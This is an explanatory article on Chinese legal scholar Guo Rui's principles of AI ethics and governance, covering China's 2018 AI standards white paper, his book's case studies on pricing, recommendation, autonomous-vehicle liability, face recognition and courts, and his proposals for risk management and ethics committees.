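# Guo Rui (郭锐) on the ethics and legal governance of AI in China

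## Guo Rui, China's AI standards and his two principles

Guo Rui (郭锐) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on corporate law, disability rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He helped write China's first white paper on AI standards, published in 2018, and led the drafting of a 2019 report on the ethical risks of AI. His book *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的伦理和治理) came out in August 2020. Guo starts from two principles: AI's final goal must be to realise humanity's fundamental interests, and somebody must bear responsibility for what AI systems do.

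Guo earned his first law degrees at China University of Political Science and Law, then an LL.M. and an S.J.D., the research doctorate in law, at Harvard. According to *Rui Guo*, a profile by the Fairbank Center, Harvard's centre for Chinese studies, he was a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, where he led a disability law clinic and taught corporate law and AI ethics. His other research covers state power's influence on Chinese companies, and corporate social responsibility under Chinese conditions. An earlier biography, in Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, lists him as associate professor and director of Renmin's Center for Social Responsibility and Governance. The Fairbank Center profile describes the Renmin post in the past tense and lists him as a visiting scholar for 2024–25, with a parallel visiting post in East Asian Legal Studies at Harvard Law School.

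### How China makes AI standards

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different makers build, test or describe a product in the same way. In China, the Standardization Administration oversees this work. It is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency, according to the notes to *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, a translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET. Separate technical committees draft standards for information technology, information security, industrial automation, audio and video, and transport. AI spans all of these fields, and by 2018 the committees had no common plan for it.

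In January 2018 the Standardization Administration approved a national AI standardization group (国家人工智能标准化总体组), with a panel of experts to advise it. The group plans China's AI standards, coordinates their technical content, decides which committee handles each standard and organises Chinese participation in international standards bodies. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Guo led the group's research on social ethics. He also sat on the AI subcommittee of the national information technology standards committee, according to the author's note in a notice of his book that the Chinese legal website 民商法律网 published in 2020.

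The same institute compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2018 Edition)* (人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）) under the guidance of the Standardization Administration. Its thirty listed contributors include Renmin University, along with Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (DigiChina, 2018), by Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, connects China's standards drive with an old grievance that Chinese representatives had no part in setting the rules of the global internet. The white paper likewise treats standards as high ground in industrial competition. Guo's pages on safety, ethics and privacy are therefore part of a document that is mainly about industrial policy.

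None of this is binding. The drafters described the 2018 white paper as a first link between technology, industry and standardization, open to revision, and they intended to include few statements of opinion. Companies may be free to ignore even a finished standard, because China's Standardization Law requires compliance only with mandatory standards and encourages the use of recommended ones. Guo's text could become binding only if later standards, laws or company rules adopted it.

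The white paper gives a mixed picture of how likely that was. Its framework for future standards has six parts, and the part on safety and ethics runs alongside all the others. Yet its list of 31 standards that China urgently needed has only one entry under safety, on monitoring security threats, and none on ethics. In the summer of 2020, Chinese ministries issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards, which CSET later translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2021). Their framework also includes "security and ethics", as the last of eight parts, according to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization.

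The national AI standardization group published the risk report in May 2019. Guo led the drafting, and his author's note gives the title as 人工智能伦理风险研究 ("Research on the Ethical Risks of AI"). The title reflects a shift from the principles he had stated in 2018 to risks, which an organisation can look for and try to reduce. The report was a study, not a standard, so it also created no legal duties.

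### What Guo wrote in 2018

Guo's part of the white paper begins with safety. A running AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may be unable to foresee all the risks. Guo then compares AI with nuclear technology, which needs large, costly installations that a state can watch. Anyone with the right skills can build an AI product on an ordinary computer, nobody can publicly trace how the program runs, and its spread is hard to control. He concludes that because traditional controls fail, regulators have to make sure that the technology and its uses meet ethical requirements. The comparison fits the copying and use of finished software better than the training of today's largest models, which requires very expensive data centres that a state can watch.

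Privacy rules had relied on users agreeing to a known collection of data. But AI can infer from that data things users never agreed to disclose, as well as things about their friends, relatives and colleagues, who agreed to nothing. Guo therefore wanted law and standards to regulate the collection and use of data directly, regardless of what users had agreed to. He also proposed software that would grant or refuse access to data on a person's behalf, depending on the situation. He warned that government departments and individual officials might misuse the personal data that AI helps them gather.

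### The two principles

In the white paper, the two principles come between safety and privacy. The principle of fundamental human interests is still called the "principle of human interests" (人类利益原则) there, and it states that AI's ultimate goal should be to realise human interests. Guo explained this as respecting human rights, bringing the greatest benefit to humanity and the natural environment, and reducing technological risk and social harm. By April 2019 he was speaking of humanity's *fundamental* interests (根本利益). The title of his 2020 English essay in the collection *AI Governance in 2019* uses "well-being of human person" instead.

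The Chinese word 人类 means humankind as a whole, while "human person" refers to the individual, and the two can conflict when a system benefits many people by wronging a few. The 2018 text includes both concerns. In the passage on safety, Guo asked that the goals of AI design agree with the interests and morals of "most humans" (大多数人类). In the passage on ethics, he listed human rights first, but he did not say which should take priority in a conflict.

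The white paper applies this principle mostly to lawmakers and educators, who are to teach people about AI ethics and keep society alert to abuse. It addresses developers through an example. Suppose a university uses machine learning to assess applications and trains the system on its past admissions. If past admissions officers discriminated by sex, knowingly or not, the data will carry that bias, and repeated calculation can make it worse. If nobody corrects it, the bias may become permanent. To follow the principle, a developer has to examine the historical data before training and the system's decisions afterwards, but Guo set no test for how much bias is too much.

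The principle of responsibility (责任原则) calls for a clear system of responsibility. During development, it must be possible to hold the responsible developers or departments to account, and once the technology is in use, there must be reasonable rules on liability and compensation. 责任 covers both moral responsibility and legal liability, which is why Jeffrey Ding wrote "principle of liability" in DigiChina's translation (2018), while Guo's English title uses "accountability".

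Guo attached a sub-principle to each of these points. Development should follow the principle of transparency (透明度原则), which means that people should know how and why an AI system reaches a decision. Without that knowledge, nobody can assign responsibility for the decision. Developers should also know where their data come from, since a data set with no visible fault may still contain prejudice, and they should watch for dangers that arise when several AI systems work together.

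That is a lot to ask of developers. Guo's example was the neural network, a system loosely modelled on connections in the brain, and he wanted people to know why it produces a specific output. But about twenty pages earlier, the technical part of the same white paper says that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gives up explainability and pursues effectiveness alone. The leading technique of the day therefore did not provide what developers were being asked for, and the white paper offers no fallback for a system that works well but that nobody can explain.

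The sub-principle for use is the consistency of rights and responsibilities (权责一致原则). Guo wanted future policy and law to ensure that companies keep necessary business data on record, that somebody supervises their algorithms, and that commercial applications undergo reasonable review. Companies could still protect their core parameters through reasonable intellectual property rights or trade secrets. He acknowledged that neither business nor government had achieved this. Engineers and design teams tended to overlook ethics, the industry was not used to weighing the needs of everyone its products affect, and companies had not balanced trade secrecy against transparency.

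*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from the German research institute MERICS, credits the white paper with three overarching considerations: human interest, liability, and consistency of rights and responsibilities. The Chinese text numbers only two principles, and treats both transparency and the consistency of rights and responsibilities as sub-principles of responsibility. Counting the sub-principles would make four, but MERICS includes the consistency of rights and responsibilities and leaves out transparency. The English translation may have caused the mistake. It renders the single term 权责一致 first as "equal rights and responsibility" and then, at the start of a new paragraph, as "consistency of rights and responsibilities", so the explanation of a sub-principle looks like a new principle.

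### Why ethics should apply to machines

Guo's argument for applying ethical principles to AI begins with the difference between AI and a tool. According to the notice of his book, AI is distinguished by its "autonomy", meaning that it now takes a deep part in human decisions, either because of the nature of the technology or because society has given it that role. A system that ranks loan applicants, for example, helps decide who gets a loan, whereas a tool like a hammer only carries out a decision its user has already made.

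The second half of that "either … or" means that a system need not be very sophisticated to raise ethical problems. A crude scoring formula takes part in a university's decisions as soon as the university lets the scores determine whom it admits. This also makes the line between AI and older technology less sharp than the notice suggests. Institutions have long based decisions on printed tables and simple formulas, and AI may differ from these only in degree.

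In spring 2019, Guo told the press that, with current technology, intelligent machines cannot yet make ethical decisions, but their decisions have ethically significant consequences. The admissions system, for example, has no notion of fairness but can still treat an applicant unfairly. His remarks appeared in an article titled *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战* ("'Intelligence Plus' Should Pay More Attention to Security Challenges"), which the 信息化协同创新专委会, a committee on digital innovation, circulated that April.

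This leaves a difficulty, because law normally addresses those who can follow it. Guo named two kinds, human beings and organisations that the law treats as persons, such as companies, and a machine is neither. He argued that ethical principles should apply to AI systems because AI simulates, extends and expands human intelligence. That description comes from the definition of AI in the white paper, where he had also called AI an extension of the human value system.

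The answer needs more argument if it means that the machine itself must obey. A company can follow a rule because people inside it read the rule and act on it, but on Guo's own account a machine cannot make ethical decisions, and calling it an extension of human intelligence does not give it that ability. The argument is much stronger if ethical principles are used to test a system's behaviour and the duties fall on the people around it. Guo's practical advice in the same article fits this reading, since he recommends defining the rights and duties of developers, producers or service providers, and users. Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University also interviewed for the article, was less hopeful about identifying who is responsible. He argued that so many parties are involved in an AI system that after a road or medical accident there may be no definite one to hold responsible,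 and the law would have to designate someone to stand in.

In the introduction to his 2020 book, Guo discussed the state of ethics. The notice prints only the headings. They begin with an "untimely" ethics (“不合时宜”的伦理学), the crisis of ethical knowledge, the "ultimate dilemma" of AI ethics and the defects of "moral algorithms", followed by ethical risk management and then "the game we cannot leave". The headings do not show how he argued, but their order suggests that he raised doubts about ethical knowledge and about building morality into code before he turned to risk management.

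### The science ministry's eight principles

Soon after Guo's principles appeared, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (*新一代人工智能治理原则*) on 17 June 2019. According to its announcement, the committee had gathered suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted widely. MERICS calls the principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.

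DigiChina's translation (2019) lists eight principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The first sets the "common well-being of humanity" as the objective of AI development, which is close to Guo's principle of fundamental human interests. Shared responsibility calls for a mechanism to clarify what developers, users and beneficiaries are each responsible for. Guo's 2018 text does not mention beneficiaries, and adding them could matter because those who profit from a system are not always those who built it or run it.

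The committee also moved transparency from responsibility, where Guo places it, to security and controllability. For Guo, transparency lets people trace a decision back to whoever should answer for it. The committee listed it among the technical qualities that systems should "continuously improve", a demand that is easier to meet and gives an injured person less to rely on. The committee gave bias its own principle, while Guo treated it as one danger to human interests. It also asked for narrower regional disparities and warned against data and platform monopolies, which Guo does not name in his two principles.

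On privacy, Guo went further than the committee by naming government departments and officials as a source of risk. The committee called for limits on the handling of personal information but did not mention the state. MERICS found a similar gap in China's emerging data protection rules, which restrict what companies may collect but leave the government almost free to use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement. MERICS also cautions that the committee's use of "human rights" does not imply that it endorses liberal democratic values. Guo used the same term in 2018, also without defining it, so he and the committee may have meant different things.

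### Too general to settle a conflict?

An obvious objection to principles of this kind is that nobody disagrees with them until two good things conflict. If a lender's AI system turns down an applicant, transparency favours telling the applicant how the system reached its result, but the consistency of rights and responsibilities lets the lender protect its core parameters. Guo's text supports both sides and draws the line with the word "reasonable" (合理), as in reasonable records, reasonable review and reasonable intellectual property rights. A court or a regulator has to decide what is reasonable. The principle of fundamental human interests has the same problem whenever the greatest benefit for humanity conflicts with the rights of particular people.

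The principles are vague partly because of the purpose Guo gave them. In 2018 he presented them as principles of consensus, resting on wide public agreement, and people agree more easily on general terms. In 2019 he described them as ethical and legal limits (界限) on AI research and use. A limit can be useful without ranking every value. For example, the principle of responsibility rules out putting a system into use, however beneficial, when nobody will answer for the harm it does. On this reading, the objection holds for hard cases but not for easy ones, which are also common.

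The objection does describe what happened next. MERICS found a large gap in China between broad ethical principles and the standards, laws and company rules that would put them into practice. It considers the gap especially pronounced in China, though not unique to it. Guo worked on the gap and left the wording of the principles much as it was. MERICS describes him as a scholar and government adviser who focuses on turning ethical guidelines into a system of governance that people can act on. His book examines specific uses of AI, including precision marketing, content recommendation, self-driving cars and the courts, and then discusses risk indicators and company ethics committees.

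## Harms and liability in the cases his book examines

Law Press in Beijing published Guo's book in August 2020 as part of a Renmin University series on the future of the rule of law. Chapters 2 to 8 each cover one use of AI: precision marketing, recommendation systems, financial risk control, self-driving cars, sex robots, public decisions and the courts.

The contents list that 民商法律网 published with its notice shows which systems Guo chose and often what worried him, but not how he argued or what he concluded. He gave his reasoning on some of these subjects elsewhere, writing about privacy and bias in the 2018 white paper and speaking about liability in 2019 and online courts in 2025. Other researchers, most of them Chinese, have studied the same systems, and their work tests several of his worries.

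### Precision marketing

Precision marketing uses data about individuals to decide which advertisements, offers and prices each of them sees. A travel site records a customer's searches and purchases, and uses a model to estimate how much she would pay. If she books the same hotel every month without comparing prices, the site can charge her more and keep its discounts for new customers. The Chinese name for this practice, 大数据杀熟, literally means using big data to "slaughter" regular customers. The usual English term is big-data price discrimination. Guo devotes a section of chapter 2 to the practice.

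In 2021 a court in Zhejiang province sided with a "diamond member" of the travel site Ctrip, whom the company had charged double a hotel's actual price. *算法孿生* ("Algorithmic Twins"), an article from the University of Hong Kong's business school, discusses this case alongside a 2018 report by Britain's financial regulator that insurers charged loyal customers high premiums even when their risk had not risen.

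Economists can defend personalised pricing with a simple example. Suppose a room costs a hotel 200 yuan to provide, and one traveller would pay 600 for it and another 300. If the hotel must charge everyone the same price, it earns most by charging 600, and the second traveller stays at home. With personalised prices, both travel and the total gain rises from 400 yuan to 500, all of which goes to the hotel. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *The Changing Logic of Regulating Algorithmic Personalised Pricing*, accepts that such pricing can widen a market and raise total welfare, but objects that the seller knows far more than the buyer and uses this advantage to take the buyer's share of the gain.

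A ban can also backfire. According to the Hong Kong article, complete price fairness may lead to tacit collusion between companies' pricing algorithms, which keeps prices high without any agreement between the companies. The article finds that similar bans can have very different effects in travel booking, where many sites sell the same rooms, and in insurance.

The last two sections of Guo's chapter move from price to the spread of the "panopticon" and the connection between the right to privacy and a person's moral agency, the capacity to make moral choices and answer for them. The panopticon is Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching (the English version of the contents list credits it to Hume). If privacy is a condition of moral agency, profiling a customer harms her even when it gets her a discount, since the site watches her as closely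 as it would to charge her more. This would also support Guo's earlier view that users' consent is not enough.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices set by automated decisions. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025), in *From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection*, prefer this approach to ordinary consumer law because control over personal data can prevent price discrimination before it starts. Yet they report that consumers very rarely win, and that some platforms now exclude regular customers from promotions instead. In January 2026, several agencies announced rules against such price discrimination on e-commerce platforms, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026). The market regulator opened an antitrust investigation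 into Ctrip the same month. Wang explains that it mainly concerns the company's interference in merchants' prices but also covers big-data price discrimination. One owner of more than ten guesthouse brands said that Ctrip set or changed his prices, and that he compares prices on two phones when he books rooms for himself.

### Content recommendation

Guo's example in chapter 3 is Toutiao (今日头条), ByteDance's news app. Such a feed predicts which items will hold a reader's attention from her past behaviour and that of similar readers. It shows her those items, records what she does, and predicts again. Guo titled the chapter "The attentiveness and betrayal of algorithms", and its last section concerns algorithms and the diversity of society. Chinese scholars usually discuss the worry about such diversity as the "information cocoon", a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein for being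 enclosed in more and more of the same information.

The evidence for information cocoons is weaker than their fame in China suggests. Liu Qiang and Zhao Qian, in *Assimilation and Alienation in Algorithmic Choice*, reviewed more than 300 foreign papers on the related idea of echo chambers. They found no consensus on whether the effect exists, and recent work abroad increasingly rejects the stronger fears. Where the effect appears, the algorithm is only one cause, along with people's preference for agreeable content and the range of sources around them. Liu and Zhao also found that Chinese research used much less data than foreign research.

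In the model Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong (2026) present in *Deconstructing the "Information Cocoon"*, personalisation and users' own cognitive biases reinforce each other and deepen the cocoon, while transparency weakens it, partly by encouraging people to look for information themselves. This result supports Guo's demand for transparency. But Qu and Xu measured personalisation and transparency as users perceive them, not as platforms set them, so we cannot tell from their study what a more open algorithm would do.

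Since 1 March 2022, Chinese platforms have had to give users a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation, as a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington research centre, explains. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies jointly issued the provisions that require this. The switch protects readers who dislike their feeds, but it does less for the diversity of society, which depends on what millions of other people read, and most of them may never use it. The provisions also have the stated aim of promoting "socialist core values", and adjusting feeds to official values could also make them more uniform.

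Toutiao's recommendations also led the video company iQIYI to sue ByteDance over users' clips of iQIYI's hit series *Story of Yanxi Palace*. iQIYI argued that ByteDance knew, or should have known, that the clips infringed its rights, according to another article translated by CSIS. The court held ByteDance liable. Users had uploaded the clips, but ByteDance's system had chosen whom to show them to. Guo regards this kind of participation in decisions as the mark of AI.

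### Financial risk control and sex robots

In finance, AI systems flag transactions that resemble past fraud and estimate which borrowers will default. Fraudsters change their methods once a system has learned the old ones, and an honest customer with unusual habits can look like a fraudster. In the headings of chapter 4, Guo describes AI risk control as "overconfident" when viewed across the whole economy, and the chapter ends with what society can do that technology cannot.

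Chapter 6, on sex robots, is more about the relation between a person and a machine than about a decision made about someone. Guo discusses the robot as a control system, possible grounds for regulating it, and the debate over whether the relation is one of master and slave.

### Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

A self-driving car's sensors detect its surroundings, and its software identifies objects, predicts their movements and chooses a path. At level 3 of automation, a person must take over when the car asks. At level 4, the car needs no such help within its operating area. In June 2024, four Chinese ministries named nine consortia to test cars of both levels on public roads, as Wei Chao (2024) notes in *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*. Companies were already running large driverless taxi services in Wuhan, Chongqing, Beijing and Shenzhen.

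Chapter 5 of Guo's book covers self-driving technology, then the trolley problem, then the assignment of responsibility. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The version for cars asks whether software should sacrifice the passenger to save pedestrians. Unlike a human driver, who would react in an instant, a programmer makes this choice months earlier for every car that runs the code.

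Chinese philosophers disagree about whether self-driving cars need moral rules for choosing victims in a crash. Li Dashan, in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, thinks a car should drive like an expert. In Li's view, it needs rules for things like traffic law, but a utilitarian formula for choosing victims is unnecessary and unworkable, and would make it drive worse. Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, reply that following traffic law is not morality. They want the government to set one compulsory moral standard for the industry, which they say would reduce losses, help identify who is responsible and increase public trust.

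Li has the stronger argument about priorities. Wei lists dirty or covered sensors, misjudged distances and unidentified faults as causes of crashes, and none of these requires a choice between victims. Still, a car that always brakes in its lane distributes risk in a particular way, even if its programmers never saw this as an ethical choice. Luo and Mei's proposal would at least make that choice public.

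### Who answers for a crash

In 2019 Guo proposed that the law define separate rights and duties for technology developers, producers or service providers, and users. According to the "Intelligence Plus" article, he wanted self-driving cars and drones to come into use safely. He did not list the duties.

Suppose mud covers a sensor on a driverless taxi, the software treats the missing signal as an empty road, and the car hits a pedestrian. The developer's duty might be to make the software detect a blocked sensor and stop the car. The taxi company, as service provider, might have to clean and inspect its cars and keep their driving records. The passenger would have little to do except avoid interfering, whereas the owner of a level 3 car would also have to take over when asked. An investigator could check each duty against the records. If the company skipped an inspection and the software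 also lacked a warning, the company and the developer would both have to pay, and the law would still need a rule for dividing the damages between them.

Tian Haiping doubted that anyone could find a definite responsible party. His list of candidates, which includes algorithm developers, manufacturers, operators and telecommunications providers, is longer than Guo's. Part of the difficulty is getting evidence, because several parties had duties, the pedestrian cannot tell which of them failed, and the companies hold the records. Guo's demands for transparency and proper business records would help with this.

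Guo's separate duties would not help if everyone had done what the law required and the car still hit somebody, because nobody would have broken a duty. The law would then have to name a party who pays regardless of fault, which is close to Tian's suggestion of a designated stand-in. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations do this for compensation. When a fully self-driving car with no driver is responsible for a crash, its owner or manager pays first, and can then recover the money from the producer or seller if a defect caused the harm. The two proposals fit together well, since the stand-in compensates the victim and Guo's separate duties help decide who bears the cost in the end.

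Criminal law is harder to adapt because it cannot punish one party for another's fault. Pi Yong, in *On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Self-Driving Cars*, argues that existing Chinese offences apply to almost no one when the car was driving itself. He proposes making producers responsible for safety both when they build the cars and while the cars are in use, with criminal penalties for serious refusals to manage the risk. Wei thinks existing negligence principles cover more cases. In Wei's view, a manufacturer whose design defect creates an unlawful risk can be guilty even if nobody can explain the algorithm's exact error, while the user may rely on the car to obey traffic law.

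In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), Zhai Siming, Wang Lin and Liu Peng ran seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged crashes that caused a pedestrian the same injuries. In both China and South Korea, participants held passengers in driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither had any control over the vehicle. If the law barely addresses users' duties, passengers could therefore receive blame they do not deserve, which is a good reason to define those duties as Guo proposed.

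### Predictive policing and face recognition

Chapter 7 covers AI in public decisions, including predictive policing and face recognition, and ends with a call to move away from "simplification". Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who may commit them. But the records also reflect where officers looked, so more patrols in one district lead to more recorded offences there, and patrols return because of the next forecast. Guo's admissions example from 2018 has a similar feedback loop.

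Face recognition converts an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored ones. It can confirm that a hotel guest matches her identity card, or pick one person out of a crowd without consent. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, show that Chinese law restrains companies much more than the state. Companies need separate consent to process face data, but there is an exception for public security, which officials can interpret very broadly. A company that misuses the data faces civil and administrative liability, while a government agency faces only administrative liability, which relies on state bodies to correct themselves.

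Two law professors filed lawsuits over face recognition, with different results. Guo Bing, who is not Guo Rui, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had required annual pass holders to have their faces scanned. In April 2021 an appeal court held the park liable for using his facial data without consent. The other professor failed to stop the use of face recognition in Beijing's metro stations. Lee and Zhou also describe how people in Henan manipulated the Covid "health code" app in 2022 to stop bank customers from retrieving their money. Those held responsible, including a member of the province's big data authority, received administrative and Party sanctions. Guo Rui had warned in 2018 that officials could misuse personal data in this way.

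The rules have since become more specific. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since 1 June, forbid making face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would serve the same purpose. According to the law firm Dacheng, other regulations allow cameras in public spaces only when public security requires them. That limits shops and property managers, but Lee and Zhou worry about the public security exception.

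### Algorithmic discrimination

Guo discusses algorithmic discrimination most clearly in the admissions example, where the harm may be unintended and a careful developer could correct it. GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* describes the Chinese state's use of face recognition and other AI to target and categorise Uyghurs. Better data would not fix this, because the system is doing what its operators want. Guo's principle of fundamental human interests would condemn such a use if it gives any weight to respect for human rights, but his advice to developers assumes that they are trying to be fair.

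He returned to the subject briefly in an autumn 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*. He said companies will have to take on responsibilities they have never had, including "protecting vulnerable groups from automated harms". He also spoke about his disability-rights work and the need to develop that field in China, but he did not say that algorithms discriminate against disabled people.

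### Will algorithms replace judges?

One section of chapter 8 considers whether algorithms will replace the administration of justice. Li Zheng, in *Artificial Intelligence and Fact-Finding*, distinguishes four levels at which AI enters court work. It can do routine jobs such as searching for statutes, assist with documents and evidence, predict outcomes from past judgments, or take part in the decision, for example by calculating a sentence or the risk of reoffending. He sees establishing facts as particularly difficult for AI, because it relies mainly on probability rather than cause and effect. Evidence that most similar defendants were guilty does not establish what a particular defendant did.

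Chinese courts adopted such tools early. Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases guides officials through procedure and offers standardised decisions, according to Shuai Yinan's *The Real Possibility and Necessary Limits of AI-Assisted Adjudication* (2020). It works less well in complex or novel cases. Ma Changshan similarly argues in *The Reshaping Effect of Judicial AI and Its Limits* that AI can promote formal justice, the equal application of rules, but can hardly deliver substantive justice in difficult cases. Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen found benefits when they surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. Technology helps courts reduce backlogs and gives litigants cheaper ways to settle disputes, according to Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*.

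In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said in its opinions on AI in the courts that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and that responsibility stays with the judge. But a judge who almost never departs from the system's suggestions has handed over much of the decision, and it is not clear how often busy judges will depart from them.

By 2025 Guo was more concerned with disputes that never reach a judge. He told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that China had "smart court" projects for online dispute resolution as early as 2017 and 2018, and mentioned Beijing's Internet Court. He also described a pilot programme at the e-commerce company Alibaba that processed more than 90% of small-claim disputes, presumably those on its own platforms. He asked whether, if such systems resolve most routine disputes, law is still located mainly in public courts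 that apply rules everyone can know, or increasingly in "private platforms and opaque algorithms". The Supreme People's Court's opinions govern courts but do not apply to Alibaba. A shopper who loses on the platform can still sue, but may well decide that a small purchase is not worth the trouble.

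## How he would govern AI through risk management, standards and law

Chapter 9 of Guo's book looks at what an organisation can do before harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards and may never be brought if the loss is small. The chapter's title presents risk management as a "new approach" (新思路) to AI ethics and governance. Its three sections cover indicators of ethical risk, best practices for managing it, and ethics committees, with companies as the example. The notice of the book lists only these headings, not the indicators he chose or the powers he would give a committee. However, the general method is familiar from other kinds of risk, and his earlier writing describes some of what a company would have to check.

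### Indicators, practices and a committee

Ethical risk management treats wrongs such as discrimination the way a bank treats loan defaults, by expecting some to happen and planning for them. An organisation estimates how likely and how serious each wrong is, reduces the worst, and keeps checking while the AI system is in use. People who cannot agree on a definition of fairness may still agree that a system needs attention if it makes twice as many mistakes about women as about men.

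An indicator is something a company can measure as a sign of harm. Fairness can't be measured directly, for example, but a company can count mistakes for each group. The company also needs a threshold at which somebody must act. The practices are the routines for producing these figures and acting on them, such as examining training data, testing before launch and keeping records of decisions. Guo had asked for several of these in 2018. A committee decides which harms to measure, how much harm is too much, and whether a product may launch.

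Guo recommended such committees before the book came out. MERICS cites a July 2019 article in the *Beijing News* on how AI companies should form them. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say a company has to choose the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, way of making decisions and resources. They ask whether the board's decisions should be binding, which matters because a committee that can only advise will struggle to stop a profitable product.

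An invented example, not one of Guo's, shows the steps. Suppose a food-delivery company has built software that assigns orders to couriers and sets a deadline for each. Before launch, the company lists the harms it can foresee. Couriers may ride through red lights to meet deadlines, and some may lose income unfairly. The company will measure the first harm by counting accidents per 100,000 deliveries and the second by comparing the share of late orders between groups of couriers.

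In a trial, hearing couriers deliver 4% of their orders late and deaf couriers 9%. Deaf couriers lose time because they cannot phone customers when they have trouble finding the door. The software gives more orders to punctual couriers, so deaf couriers receive fewer, although nobody intended this. The committee allows a gap of at most two percentage points between the two groups' late rates, so it blocks the launch. Engineers add text messaging and allow more time for difficult addresses, which reduces the gap to 1.5 points. The committee then approves the software on condition that the company checks the figures every month. Six months later, an update shortens the deadlines and accidents rise from three to five per 100,000 deliveries. The company's monthly check reveals this, and the committee orders the company to restore the old deadlines.

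By setting the limit at two percentage points, the company decides how much disadvantage it will accept for deaf couriers. To calculate the gap, it must record who is deaf, which is sensitive information. A harm that nobody listed at the start has no indicator, which is a good reason to have couriers on the committee. Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that he hopes his work makes people ask "whose voices are missing" from legal reforms, a question that also applies to a company committee.

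*Ethical Risk of AI and Its Governance* (人工智能的伦理风险及其治理), an article in a Beihang University journal, takes a similar position. It analyses ethical risk in terms of algorithms, data and applications, and concludes that "continuous risk management" (持续性风险管理) is the better way to govern AI. In the delivery example, the data are the records of past orders, the algorithm ranks couriers by punctuality, and the application puts people under time pressure in traffic. Like Guo's book, the article also discusses precision marketing, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. But the journal's abstract page lists no author, and the shared cases are not enough to attribute the article to Guo.

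### What he gives to ethics, standards and law

Guo's work since 2018 suggests a rough division of labour between ethics, technical standards and law. Ethics sets the goal of AI and the limits on its use. Technical standards can turn these into requirements that engineers can test. For example, a standard could specify how every delivery company calculates the gap in late orders, so that outsiders can compare the results. Law makes companies do what they might otherwise avoid, and Guo had already said it should cover data collection, record-keeping and the separate duties of developers, providers and users.

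The book's closing discussion has three headings: alertness to risk, planning a response, and the role of law. The contents list does not explain what that role is. In his 2025 interview, Guo described law as "formally organizing our deepest disagreements" so that they do not destroy us. He valued rules that are stable and public. A company committee's rules are usually neither, since management can rewrite its charter and it meets in private. Guo's account of law is therefore a reason not to leave AI ethics to companies, though he did not draw this conclusion himself.

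He also said that many ethical principles for AI, a field he had worked in himself, address specific issues and miss the bigger picture. That could be an argument for one broad AI law, or for lawyers to think more broadly. Guo has made no known statement for or against such a law, and his proposals would fit into one law or several.

### Can companies police themselves?

MERICS doubts that company ethics committees change much. Megvii, a face recognition company, was one of the few Chinese firms that had created one by 2021. The committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblower procedure. But one of its listed international members said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. Uniview, a surveillance camera maker, pointed to its ethics code and ethics panel when reporters asked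 about its software for tracking Uyghurs.

Commercial pressure is part of the problem. In the delivery example, longer deadlines protect couriers but may send customers to a faster rival. The state adds its own pressure, because it supports AI companies and is often a major customer. According to MERICS, companies have political, financial and reputational incentives to supply what the security services want, and little ability to refuse.

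Companies have some reason to act early, since a scandal can bring in regulators. When the face-swapping app ZAO appeared in August 2019, users objected almost immediately to its handling of their data. Regulators demanded corrections from its parent company, and WeChat restricted some access to the app. But this pressure works only when the public can see the harm and is free to complain about it, so it gives little protection to people under police surveillance.

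Guo knows these pressures from his research on corporate law. He said in the interview that Party committees, boards and shareholder meetings exist side by side in Chinese corporations, and that AI companies will need structures that satisfy both the market and the Party-state. An ethics committee would have to compete with these bodies, so it is most useful against harms that benefit nobody powerful, like the disadvantage to deaf couriers. Wang Yanyu (2020) goes further in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), arguing that ethical constraints and company self-governance may fail against the major risks of future AI.

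### From voluntary committees to compulsory review

China has since made many of these measures compulsory. There is no evidence that Guo influenced the new rules, but they are broadly consistent with what he had recommended.

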